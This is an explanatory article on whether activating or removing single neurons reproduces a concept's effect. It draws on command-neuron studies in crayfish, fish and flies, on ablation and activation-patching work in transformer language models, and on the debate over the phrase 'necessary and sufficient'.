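# Does activating or removing a single neuron reproduce a concept's effect? Evidence from brains and artificial networks

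## What it would mean for one neuron to reproduce a concept's effect

Some neurons respond to a recognisable thing. Neuroscientists have recorded cells in the human brain that fire when a person sees one particular face, and nerve fibres that fire when one small patch of skin is touched. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, also have neurons, but these are numbers that rise and fall with the input. Some respond to equally recognisable things. For example, one neuron in a 2019 language model was most active on military passages that ended in "base" or "bases".

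Findings like these raise two questions. If a researcher activates such a neuron, does the animal or model behave as if the thing the neuron responds to were present? If the researcher removes the neuron, does that thing lose its usual effect? Researchers have run both kinds of experiment on crayfish, flies, rats, people and language models. The experiments are hard to compare, partly because activating a living cell differs from overwriting a number in a program, and partly because "this neuron causes that behaviour" has several meanings, some much easier to prove than others.

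### Neurons in brains and in transformers

A neuron in a brain is a cell with a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other cells raise or lower that voltage, and when it crosses a threshold the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon, to its synapses, the junctions where it usually releases a chemical onto other cells. Excitatory cells make the cells they contact more likely to fire, and inhibitory cells make them less likely to. A cell's spikes are all much alike, so its "activity" usually means how many it fires per second, and sometimes also when it fires them. In most of the brain, one spike at one synapse is far too weak to make the next cell fire on its own. Removing a neuron can also raise activity elsewhere if that neuron is inhibitory.

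Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) comes from attention, which carries information from one token's position to another, and m(i) comes from the feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. After the last layer the model turns the stream into a score, the logit, for every token that might come next.

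The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the block's output as a sum with one term per neuron:

m = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ + b, with hᵢ = ReLU(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the incoming stream, kᵢ and vᵢ are lists of numbers that stay fixed after training, b is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The activation h measures how well x matches the pattern kᵢ, and the block adds h times vᵢ to the stream. Newer models use a smoother function than ReLU and often multiply in a second factor that depends on the input, which lets h go negative, but they still add h times vᵢ to the stream.

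Suppose a researcher's code overwrites h with some other value a. The neuron used to contribute hv and now contributes av. Neurons in the same layer do not take input from one another, so all the other terms stand, and the stream changes by exactly

(a − h)v

Setting a to zero subtracts hv from the stream, and setting it to ten times its usual value adds 9hv. If the model uses the vector u to score a token at the output, that token's logit changes directly by (a − h)(u · v), apart from a final rescaling. The change also has indirect effects, because later layers compute on the altered stream and may amplify the change or cancel it. The researcher therefore has to run the model to learn the full effect, even though the initial change to the stream is known exactly.

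It is convenient to have one word for both kinds of neuron. A *unit* is one neuron in a brain or one activation h in an artificial network. (A "feature", in the usage of people who study language models, is usually a direction spread over many units, and so a different object.)

### Forcing a unit on and taking it out

Stimulation means raising a unit's activity from outside. In a brain, an experimenter does this by passing current through an electrode or shining light on cells that carry a light-sensitive protein. Ablation means removing the unit's contribution, which in a brain requires killing or silencing the cell. Both methods are imprecise. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) point out in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* that current from an electrode also excites axons passing nearby, and that experimenters can control a firing rate only indirectly, by changing things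 that influence it.

Code can ablate a neuron precisely, but the experimenter has to choose a value to replace its activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares four choices: zero, the neuron's average over other prompts, its value on some different prompt, and its value on one chosen source prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero, the seemingly natural meaning of "off", in its main experiments, but acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids zeroing because it can damage performance in ways unrelated to what the neurons do.

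How much this matters depends on *dose*, which is how far the intervention pushes the unit from its normal value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) defines dose precisely for models that judge statements true or false. It uses pairs of statements that differ only in the asserted fact, and places every possible replacement value for a neuron on a scale λ. On this scale, +1 is the neuron's own activation on the statement at hand, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. If the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2. "Removing" the neuron by replacing 3 with 0 then gives λ = −2, which is well past its activation on the false statement.

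### What "cause" means here

In *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, Barack, Miller and colleagues (2022) argue that neuroscientists should stop using the word "causality" for several different concepts. Their example is an animal that has learned to fear a sound. Many neuroscientists would agree that the amygdala, a region central to fearful memories, causes the fearful behaviour and that the ear does not. This sense of causality is *causal production*, which picks out the events most integral to making the effect happen. In a broader sense, *causal dependence*, the ear is also a cause because the behaviour depends on it. The third sense, *causal demonstration*, is about evidence, and it counts as a cause anything that changes the outcome when an experimenter perturbs it at random, which would include both the ear and the amygdala. Experiments on single units can show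 causality in this third sense, but people who ask whether a neuron "is" the concept tend to be asking about production, which is a much stronger claim.

Notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing a unit's activity from setting it. P(behaviour | unit = a) is how often the behaviour occurs when the unit happens to be at a. P(behaviour | do(unit = a), background) is how often it occurs when something from outside sets the unit to a, with everything else in the stated background. The two can differ widely, because a unit may be active only as a by-product of whatever drives the behaviour. Jazayeri and Afraz describe the *do* operation as cutting the unit off from everything that normally influences it while leaving intact its influence on whatever lies downstream. The outside cause need not be a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*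 defines an intervention simply as a suitably external causal process.

The background can be the animal's alertness, the rest of the prompt or the state of every other unit. Researchers most often overstate a result by leaving the background out of the formula.

### Five claims about a unit

*Selectivity*, the weakest claim, is that the unit tends to be active when the concept is present. In symbols, P(unit active | concept) exceeds P(unit active | no concept), with no *do* applied to the unit. Geva and colleagues tested something close to this. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, gave human experts the 25 text fragments that most activated each one, and found that the experts could name at least one pattern for every neuron. This doesn't show how the neurons affect the model's output. Similarly, an experimenter who plays a sound at random moments can prove that the sound drives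 a neuron, but learns only a correlation between the neuron and the animal's response.

*Participation* means that the unit produces part of the effect when the effect occurs normally. It is hard to measure because removing one participating unit may cause no visible change.

*Sufficiency in context* compares P(behaviour | do(unit = a), no concept, background) with the same probability without intervention on the unit. If stimulation makes a rare behaviour reliable, the unit is sufficient at that value and in that background. Some studies of language models use "sufficient" for a different test. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) silences nearly all the feed-forward neurons in the chosen layers and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction with the few that remain. This shows that those few can support the behaviour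 when the input already prompts it and attention and the other layers are intact, but not that activating them would produce the behaviour without such an input.

A unit is *necessary in context* if, when the concept is present and the behaviour would normally follow, P(behaviour | do(unit = 0), concept, background) falls to what it would be without the concept. Another replacement value can be used if zero is a bad one. The ear in the fear example passes this test even though it has no special connection to fear. In brains, the test can also mislead through *diaschisis*, in which damage in one place stops a distant region from working properly by depriving it of input. The experimenter then credits the lost function to the damaged site instead of the distant region.

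Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a unit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, since other routes to the same behaviour may exist. Their standard for necessity is also stricter than an average over many trials. It requires that the output on a particular input would have been different without the unit. Researchers can't repeat exactly the same trial in an animal, but they can rerun a language model on the identical prompt with one activation changed. This comes much closer to testing necessity in a single case, though Joshi and colleagues leave open when such a rerun settles it.

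*Equivalence* is the strongest claim. Stimulating the unit matches the concept's normal effect in kind, in size and in how it depends on context.

Researchers easily shift from one of these claims to another. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on how models work internally and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They call these *potential* gaps because a verb like "encodes" may just be the field's usual wording. In neuroscience, the dispute has centred on the phrase "necessary and sufficient", which combines two of the five claims without specifying the dose or the background.

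### Ten units and a threshold

A toy case shows how much those two omissions matter. Ten units each output 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and a behaviour occurs if the outputs sum to at least 5. An experimenter then intervenes on one unit.

| The other nine units | This unit | Sum | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| all at 1 (concept present) | left alone at 1 | 10 | yes |
| all at 1 (concept present) | forced to 0 | 9 | yes |
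| all at 0 (concept absent) | forced to 1 | 1 | no |
| all at 0 (concept absent) | forced to 5 | 5 | yes |
| four at 1, five at 0 | forced to 1 | 5 | yes |
| four at 1, five at 0 | forced to 0 | 4 | no |

The unit and its wiring are the same in every row. When the other units are silent, setting the unit to its normal value is not sufficient for the behaviour, so P(behaviour | do(unit = 1), others silent) is 0. Raising it to five times that value makes the probability 1. The unit is also not necessary when the concept is fully present and all ten units are active. But when exactly four others are active, the unit at its normal value is both sufficient and necessary. An experimenter who tested it with four others active would report that it controls the behaviour, while one who tested it with all ten active would report that it has no effect.

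A single unit still supplies a tenth of the sum every time the concept appears. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a way to measure such a contribution, using elections as an example. Someone who votes for a candidate who wins 11–0 is less responsible for the victory than if the count had been 6–5. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) works out the values. In the 11–0 vote, five other votes would have to change before any one vote became critical, so each voter's responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1. The same calculation applies to the units. With all ten active, an experimenter would have to silence five others before the loss of this one stopped the behaviour, so its responsibility is 1/6. With exactly five active, each active unit has responsibility 1.

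Changing the threshold changes which experiment is informative. At a threshold of 10 the units form an AND gate, so losing any one of them stops the behaviour, but no single unit at its normal value can start it. At a threshold of 1 they form an OR gate, so any one unit can start the behaviour, and losing just one doesn't stop it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that, in language models, restoring one component at a time misses the inputs to an AND gate, while corrupting one at a time misses the inputs to an OR gate. A null result from one kind of intervention is therefore weak evidence until someone has tried the other.

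Real feed-forward layers seem more like the ten units than like a single switch, at least in the one model that Geva and colleagues examined. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any individual neuron in it. The model is old and small by present standards, so these figures may not apply to newer, larger models.

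### Activity that the system never produces by itself

One row of the table looks suspicious because the experimenter forced a unit to 5, when the units otherwise output only 0 or 1. That value is outside the *natural range*, which is the set of activity levels and patterns that occur without intervention.

The pattern of activity across neurons matters as well as the level of activity in each one. Jazayeri and Afraz picture the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Wiring and shared input confine the point to a small part of that space, which they call the intrinsic manifold. Their analogy is a Martian who can move every atom in a clock. The Martian learns very little by moving atoms at random, but a lot by moving all the atoms of one cogwheel together so that the wheel turns. If the concept in the toy case always switches on all ten units at once,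 then the system never produces the pattern "four others at 1", even though every unit in that pattern has an ordinary value.

This problem is nearly unavoidable when changing one unit at a time, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius r. An experimenter builds a new state from the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point and the second coordinate of its top point. Each coordinate occurs naturally, but the new state lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference has no effect on later layers. But the unnatural state can also activate a normally dormant pathway, and Grant and colleagues show that such a pathway can produce exactly the behaviour the experimenter predicted. The experiment then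 appears to confirm a mechanism that the network does not normally use for the concept.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) show in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* how leaving the natural pattern can disrupt a model's answers. They asked a language model questions such as which day falls four days after Monday, and found that its internal states for the seven answers lie around a loop. When they moved the state along the loop from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in order. But when they moved it in a straight line across the middle, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the seven days. They changed a whole pattern of activity, and changing a single neuron gives even less control over where the state ends up.

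Unnatural stimulation can still be informative. Jazayeri and Afraz accept that perturbing a few neurons is always unnatural with respect to the rest of the brain, because randomising is meant to break the usual correlations. They ask people to interpret positive and negative results differently. If an unnatural perturbation selectively controls a behaviour, the neurons probably contain what drives it, and the ways in which the perturbation was unnatural probably did not matter for that behaviour. If the perturbation has no effect, the neurons may be irrelevant, too few, or active in the wrong pattern, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. They cite work on the premotor cortex of mice, where silencing a large area in one hemisphere left movement preparation intact. Silencing both hemispheres disrupted it badly, even after the researchers allowed for the larger volume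 of tissue, because neither hemisphere could then compensate for the other.

### When stimulation would count as equivalent

Equivalence needs a stated standard, and the notation supplies one. For every behaviour that the concept normally changes, and in every background within some stated set,

P(behaviour | do(unit = a), no concept, background) = P(behaviour | do(concept present), background)

with a inside the natural range. The right-hand side is what happens when the experimenter presents the real thing, ideally at random moments.

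The toy case fails this test even where stimulation works. Forcing one unit to 5 with the others silent produces the behaviour, just as the concept does. But if an inhibitory input subtracts 1 from the sum, the concept still produces the behaviour, with a sum of 9, while the forced unit does not, with a sum of 4. An experimenter could make the sums match in every background by forcing the unit to 10, even further outside its range. The forced unit would still fail to reproduce a second behaviour that depended on the other nine units rather than on the total.

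Brain stimulation can produce mismatches of this kind. Strong stimulation of the primary visual cortex makes an animal turn its eyes as though something had appeared, so judged by eye movement alone, it reproduces the effect of a visual object. But people who receive such stimulation describe an unfamiliar flash, called a phosphene. Jazayeri and Afraz also describe an experiment in which researchers used light to stimulate single cones, the retinal cells where daylight colour vision begins. Participants reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before.

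## Command neurons that trigger whole actions in crayfish, fish and flies

Some of the strongest evidence that one cell can produce a complete action comes from animals escaping danger. When something strikes a crayfish, the animal snaps its abdomen under its body and shoots away. In 1947 the physiologist C.A.G. Wiersma reported that a single spike in any of the four giant fibres, which are very thick axons along the top of the nerve cord, was enough to cause this tail-flip. This is unusual because one spike in one cell has no visible effect in most nervous tissue.

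### From a touch to a tail-flip

Crayfish have two pairs of giant fibres. The medial giants fire in response to a sudden stimulus near the head, and they bend the whole abdomen, which drives the animal straight backwards. The lateral giants fire when something suddenly touches the tail end. They bend only the front part of the abdomen, so the crayfish jumps upward and its hind end swings forward, away from the touch.

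A sharp tap on the abdomen sets off touch receptors over a wide area at almost the same moment. The receptors excite the lateral giant both directly and through a layer of sensory interneurons (cells that connect other neurons). If the combined input pushes the lateral giant past its threshold, it fires, usually once. That spike passes into the giant motor neurons, which fire within a few milliseconds of the tap and contract the flexor muscles.

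Most of the connections in this circuit are electrical. Current passes from one cell into the next, in one direction, once the sending cell's voltage exceeds the receiving cell's by a certain amount. This makes the lateral giant very sensitive to timing. When two inputs arrive together, their currents add up. If one arrives half a millisecond late, the first has already raised the lateral giant's voltage, so the voltage difference is smaller and less current flows in from the second. Some of that current also leaks back out through the first connection, which is still open. An abrupt tap therefore fires the lateral giant, but a threat that builds gradually does not, because it sets off the receptors at different times.

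One spike in the lateral giant is enough to trigger the flip because its connections to the giant motor neurons are strong enough to fire them without other inputs. The lateral giant also runs through several segments, so the muscles in those segments contract together. The same spike inhibits other cells too. It silences stretch receptors that would otherwise trigger a reflex against the bend. It limits further spikes in the giants and the motor neurons, so a harder tap does not produce a much stronger flip. It also damps the touch pathway, which keeps the flip's own movement from triggering another flip.

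"One cell, whole action" is a slight exaggeration, because the lateral giant is a chain of neurons and its spike directly produces only the bend. The neurons, one per segment, are joined so tightly by electrical connections that they behave as a single axon. By the time the abdomen is fully bent, the inhibition of its stretch receptors has worn off. The receptors respond strongly to the stretch, and their signals, together with touch signals from the movement, straighten the abdomen again.

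The crayfish also has a slower escape response that doesn't use the giant fibres. Many interneurons, each with a modest effect, fire repeatedly and drive a separate set of flexor motor neurons. This response takes many tens of milliseconds to organise, but the animal can aim the flips and repeat them to swim. A hard tap often produces one giant-fibre flip followed by a bout of this swimming. A crayfish that lost its lateral giants should therefore lose the prompt upward flip but still be able to escape in other ways.

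### The 1978 definition

The term "command neuron" became established through work that Wiersma and Ikeda published in 1964 on a different crayfish movement, the beating of the swimmerets, which are small paddles under the abdomen. In Wiersma's laboratory, Kazuo Ikeda recorded the rhythmic bursts of spikes that accompany this beating. Yoshihara and Ito (2012) recount in *Acute Genetic Manipulation of Neuronal Activity for the Functional Dissection of Neural Circuits* that he then dissected the nerve tissue linking the crayfish's ganglia, or clusters of nerve cells, and stimulated neurons one at a time until he found some that turned the bursts on or off.

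Researchers soon applied the term "command neuron" to a wide variety of cells. In *The command neuron concept* (1978), Kupfermann and Weiss complained that the term implies a critical role in normal behaviour, while most researchers used it for any neuron that evoked some response when stimulated. They had run into the problem themselves, as they recall in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990). They had been studying a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* whose connections spread so widely that it looked like an ideal command neuron. But stimulating it never evoked any behaviour and only changed activity that other neurons had already started. Meanwhile, other laboratories reported that the corresponding cells in related molluscs did evoke behaviour, and some called them command neurons.

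Kupfermann and Weiss proposed reserving the term "command neuron" for a neuron that is both necessary and sufficient for initiating a given behaviour. They set three tests. First, the experimenter records the cell while a particular stimulus evokes the behaviour, to learn how the cell normally fires. Second, the experimenter removes the cell and checks that the stimulus no longer evokes the response. Third, the experimenter fires the cell in its normal pattern and checks that this produces the complete response.

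That last test is demanding because it requires the neuron's normal firing pattern, which keeps the stimulation within the natural range, and a complete response, which excludes a cell that causes only a twitch. Wiersma's experiment comes unusually close to meeting it, because a giant fibre usually fires a single spike and he supplied just one. A neuron that passed would also come close to equivalence, the strongest of the five claims in the previous section, at least in the background the experimenter tested. The definition doesn't specify a background, although the results of several cases below depend on it.

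Kupfermann and Weiss also defined a *command system*, a group of neurons that pass the tests together but not individually. A member that produces part of the behaviour when it fires alone in its normal pattern is a command element. A member that produces nothing alone but alters what the others produce is a modulatory element. Each of the ten units in the earlier toy case, with its threshold of 5, would be a modulatory element in a command system.

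The definition was widely used but also drew much criticism. When the journal reopened the subject in 1986, one reply was titled "The command neuron concept: good in theory, difficult to justify in practice". Another was about whether the most famous neuron in the fish brain met the definition.

### Removing the Mauthner cell

Most fish have two Mauthner cells, one on each side of the hindbrain, which are the largest neurons known in any vertebrate brain. In larval zebrafish, according to *Celsr3 drives development and connectivity of the acoustic startle hindbrain circuit*, a loud sound excites hair cells in the inner ear, which signal through a nerve to the Mauthner cell on the same side. A single spike in that cell contracts the muscles along the opposite side of the body, bending the fish away from the sound into a C shape. The fish then straightens, pushing water backwards. Biologists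 call this manoeuvre a C-start.

The Mauthner cell easily passes the first of the three tests, and a single spike in it produces at least the bend, the first stage of the C-start. But it seemed to fail the removal test, because for decades researchers destroyed Mauthner cells and found that the fish could still escape quickly. The usual explanation was that smaller, similar neurons nearby took over. On that view, the cell was sufficient but not necessary for a fast escape, and it was unclear why fish maintain such an enormous neuron.

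Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020) found a different explanation in *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain forever abolishes an essential behavior*. Earlier studies had usually checked that the cell body was gone, but not the axon, which survives for a long time and keeps working. Hecker and colleagues used a laser to destroy the cell body in zebrafish larvae, then repeatedly imaged what remained of the cell while testing the same larvae with a brief vibration.

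The results depended on which part of the cell was left. Larvae that had lost only the cell body escaped as quickly as intact ones, but far less often. The degeneration later reached the initial segment, the stretch of axon next to the cell body, where other neurons also connect and can trigger a spike. Larvae that had lost this segment made no fast escapes, even when the rest of the axon was still there. The time at which the segment disappeared varied by at least 20 hours between larvae, so the time since the laser treatment could not explain the change.

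In five larvae, the team completely destroyed one Mauthner cell and left the other intact. Escapes that would have used the missing cell came later and less often. Escapes to the other side did not differ detectably, in delay or frequency, from those of 18 untreated larvae. The intact side served as a good control because a general injury would have slowed escapes to both sides. In 13 fish that had lost one cell as larvae, escapes that would have used it were still slower and rarer five months later, when the fish were adults.

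Hecker and colleagues then tested whether losing the Mauthner cells makes larvae easier to catch. They put four larvae without the cells and four normal ones into a tank with a hungry damselfly nymph, a natural predator, and repeated this in 11 tanks. After seven hours, the nymphs had caught significantly more larvae without the cells than normal ones. Larvae in which the same laser had destroyed two other neurons survived as well as untreated ones.

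The Mauthner cell passes the second test only if the behaviour is defined as a fast escape, which begins very soon after the stimulus, because fish without the cell still escape. Of the 515 adult escapes that the team analysed, 162 went to the side that had no Mauthner axon to drive it. *Survival and Axonal Outgrowth of the Mauthner Cell Following Spinal Cord Crush* describes four fish whose Mauthner cell bodies the experimenters had destroyed before crushing the top of the spinal cord. All four startled again between 61 and 253 days later. Crushing the cord should have cut any leftover axon, so other neurons probably drove these responses.

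Hecker and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a neuron from a fish depends on whether the cell body, the initial segment or the entire axon is destroyed. More than ten published experiments seemed to show that the cell was dispensable, but in many of them part of it probably still worked.

Even if the Mauthner cell clearly passed the activation and removal tests, the results would link it more to a movement than to the idea of a predator. Archerfish shoot insects off overhanging leaves with jets of water, then use a C-start to turn towards where the insect will land. *The archerfish predictive C-start* (Schuster, 2023) reports that these feeding starts have the same kinematics as escapes by the same fish. If the Mauthner cell triggers both, then activating it reproduces a movement that the fish uses for both escape and feeding.

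### When the animal has to be ready

The fast escape of a fish or crayfish can start at almost any time. Other single-cell effects appear only while the animal is engaged in another behavior. A flying cricket steers away from ultrasound, which hunting bats emit. Thomas Nolen and Ronald Hoy reported in 1984 that one ultrasound-sensitive interneuron controls this turn. When they made the cell fire by injecting current, a flying cricket steered as though it had heard a bat. When they kept the cell from firing during real ultrasound, the turn disappeared. But making the cell fire in a cricket that was not flying produced no turn.

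So the cricket neuron meets the 1978 criteria in flight and fails them at rest, with no change in its own activity. Being in flight is part of the cause, as it is when a real bat calls, since a resting cricket doesn't steer then either. In this respect the stimulated neuron matches the concept's normal effect quite well, and its failure to trigger steering at rest should not count against it. The title of Hoy's 1986 reply raises a harder question, whether the criteria define only command neurons. The cricket cell is a sensory interneuron that carries information about ultrasound towards the brain. Any bottleneck between the ear and the muscles could pass the same tests, whether or not anyone would call it a command neuron.

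Fruit flies also have a giant fibre, which drives an escape jump. This jump was among the first behaviours that researchers triggered by remote control. Yoshihara and Ito describe how Lima and Miesenböck gave the giant fibre cells an ion channel that opens in response to ATP, a common molecule in cells. They injected the flies with inactive ATP and activated it with a flash of light. The flies jumped and beat their wings.

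Natural threats complicate this result. *The functional organization of descending sensory-motor pathways in Drosophila* (2018) notes that flies need the giant fibre only for a particular fast take-off and can also take off without it. When a dark shape looms towards the fly, the effect of a giant-fibre spike also depends on its timing relative to spikes in other neurons running from the brain to the body. A flash of light in an otherwise undisturbed fly does not reveal this dependence on timing, because there is little competing activity.

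For some behaviours, the relevant background lasts only a short part of the animal's life. When a fruit fly larva finishes growing, it glues itself to a surface before turning into a pupa. Fernandez-Acosta, Zanini and colleagues (2025), in *Triggering and modulation of a complex behavior by a single peptidergic command neuron in Drosophila*, traced this behaviour to neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord and release Mip, a peptide (a small protein-like messenger). There are two of these neurons, a matching pair, despite the word "single" in the title.

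When the researchers silenced the pair electrically, the gluing behaviour disappeared completely. When they activated the pair with light, the larvae performed a similar behaviour, but only during a restricted period of development. A surge of the hormone ecdysone normally starts the transformation, then a signal from the skin to the nervous system allows the gluing stage to begin, and the neurons act after that signal. Outside that developmental period, the rest of the system apparently isn't ready to respond to them.

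Besides silencing the neurons, the researchers reduced production of Mip. This affected the sustained contraction of the body, the alternation of contractions that travel along it, and the waving of the head. Mip acts through a receptor on other neurons in the nerve cord. The pair therefore triggers the sequence and also adjusts its parts through Mip. Silencing the pair removes both influences, so that experiment alone could not have distinguished them. Activating the pair with light produced gluing-*like* behaviour. The 1978 standard requires a complete response and a normal firing pattern, and activation with light doesn't establish either.

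### Fly neurons that act by recruiting others

The crayfish lateral giant reaches the motor neurons almost directly, but a fly command neuron's effect may depend on many other neurons that it activates. A fly's brain has about 130,000 neurons, and about 1,300 *descending neurons* connect it to the nerve cord that moves the legs and wings, according to *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila*. Activating two or four of these descending neurons can make a fly walk, groom or lay eggs. Researchers call such cells "command-like" because activating them is sufficient for the behaviour but nobody has shown that the behaviour requires them.

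Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024), in *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, asked whether such cells act alone. They switched on three kinds with light for five seconds at a time while recording from the axons of other descending neurons in the neck. In every case, other descending neurons became active too. A complete map of the fly brain's connections shows that all three kinds make direct and probably excitatory connections to other descending neurons, which could explain the result.

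To test whether the recruited neurons mattered, Braun and colleagues removed the flies' heads. A decapitated fly can survive and move for hours. The axons of the command-like neurons run through the neck into the nerve cord, where light can still fire them, but they can no longer recruit other neurons in the brain.

| Neurons activated | Behaviour in an intact fly | Other descending neurons they contact directly | Complete behaviour without the head? |
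|---|---|---|---|
| DNp09 (2 cells) | walks forwards | 32 | no |
| aDN2 (2 cells) | grooms its antennae | 23 | no |
| MDN (4 cells) | walks backwards | 14 | yes |

The cells with the most partners depended on them most. Without their networks, these cells produced only simple, stereotyped movements. Braun and colleagues tested nine more kinds of command-like neuron, and the results supported the same pattern. *Distributed control of motor circuits for backward walking in Drosophila* (Feng, Sen and colleagues, 2020) had treated the backward-walking cells as the standard example of command-type control, and they remained so.

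Decapitation removes the recruited neurons along with everything else in the brain, including sensory signals that might help a fly to walk forwards. Braun and colleagues also tried the gentler method of silencing the recruited neurons with light, but this reached only some of them and made the flies groom, which spoiled the measurement. The loss of behaviour matched the number of partners, which is the best reason to think the missing network caused it, since a general effect of losing the head would not obviously spare backward walking.

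The team also worried that light might drive a neuron much harder and more steadily than anything in the fly's normal life, and that only this unnatural firing recruited the others. So they compared the activity evoked by light with activity during the same behaviour when the fly produced it unprompted or, for grooming, in response to a puff of air. For backward walking, the two patterns were largely similar. For forward walking, most of the recruited neurons behaved alike in both conditions, but the light also strongly activated a small group that stayed quiet when the fly walked forwards unprompted. The stimulated fly is therefore not quite in the same internal state as a fly that starts walking forwards unprompted, so the match in behaviour does not amount to full equivalence.

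Activating DNp09 is sufficient to make an intact fly walk because it recruits thirty-odd other neurons, which excite more neurons in turn, and the walking depends heavily on them. The activation still causes the walking, but DNp09 does not contain the instructions for it.

### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

Hardly any neuron meets the strict standard. In *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, the blogger Neurocritic (2018) reports someone else's count of just three: one in lobsters, one in *Aplysia* and one in fruit flies. The Mauthner cell is not among them. Yet the phrase "necessary and sufficient" is very common in papers about much larger groups of neurons, and in 2018 two biologists proposed abandoning it.

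The count comes from Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, who consider the phrase a misuse of formal logic. In logic, a condition is necessary and sufficient for something if the two hold in exactly the same cases. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square. Biological results don't meet this standard, because a neuron may trigger a behaviour that other neurons can trigger too. The Yoshiharas add that biologists can't prove the universal negatives that the logical phrase would require, such as that no other route to the behaviour exists.

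Read this way, the phrase is false of the Mauthner cell and escape, because fish without the cell still escape, though slowly. The match is much closer for *fast* escapes, since Hecker and colleagues saw none after the cell's initial segment was ablated. But they tested zebrafish with a vibration and a loudspeaker, and a logical equivalence would have to hold for every stimulus a fish could meet. Defining a fast escape as one that the Mauthner cell drives would make the claim true by definition, and the ablation would then prove nothing. Hecker and colleagues avoided this by measuring delay and turning speed directly.

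Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that no biologist uses "necessary and sufficient" in the logician's sense. For about 70 years, geneticists have used the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments. A gene is "necessary" if disabling it stops a process, and "sufficient" if adding or boosting it makes the process occur in excess, or at a time or place where it normally wouldn't. Because the two results come from different experimental conditions, nobody should expect them to form a definition together. Anderson and Sternberg also find it obvious that "sufficient" means sufficient within a living organism, since no one believes that a gene in a test tube of water would do anything.

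The shorthand "necessary and sufficient" suits the Mauthner cell better than most neurons because both tests apply to the same individual cell. A spike in the left cell bends the fish to the right, and loss of the left cell abolishes fast bends to the right. Anderson and Sternberg concede that the shorthand becomes ambiguous when the experimenter manipulates many cells, because some may be responsible for the result of activation and others for the result of silencing. They recommend writing "necessary and also sufficient, as a population" in such cases. Even a pair of neurons can be ambiguous. Two interneurons control feeding in fruit flies, and activating one might be enough to start feeding while stopping it requires silencing both. Experiments can sometimes separate the members of a pair. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) describes an experiment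 in which a light-sensitive protein appeared at random in one or both members of a pair of steering neurons. Flies turned when light activated only one.

The Mauthner cell is necessary for fast escape, although "not necessary" was a fair summary of the ablation experiments for decades. Anderson and Sternberg warn that negative results from lesions are hard to interpret, mainly because other neurons may compensate. In this case, an incomplete lesion is the more likely explanation. The problem would have been much easier to notice if the summary had stated which part was removed and when the animals were tested.

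The Yoshiharas also complain that a neuron can be necessary for a behaviour in a trivial way. If an animal stops fighting after losing the neurons that move its legs, the loss may only have made it less energetic. Anderson and Sternberg reply with the example of a car, which needs petrol to move. Adding more petrol doesn't make it go faster, but pressing harder on the accelerator does. They call the petrol *permissive* and the accelerator *instructive*, and point out that activation experiments can tell the two apart. The Mauthner cell is instructive by this test, because a spike in it starts the movement. The one-sided ablation also helps rule out a trivial effect, since a fish that had merely become weak or sluggish would not escape normally in one direction.

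The Yoshiharas would replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing", according to *The phrase "necessary and sufficient"* (2018), a summary of their paper by the European Association of Science Editors. "Inducing" is arguably better because it doesn't suggest that nothing else is needed. "Indispensable" has the same weakness as "necessary", since whether the Mauthner cell is indispensable still depends on whether one means fast escapes or all escapes, and on which part of the cell the experimenter removed. Anderson and Sternberg dismiss the substitution as trading one piece of shorthand for another, and they seem right about this.

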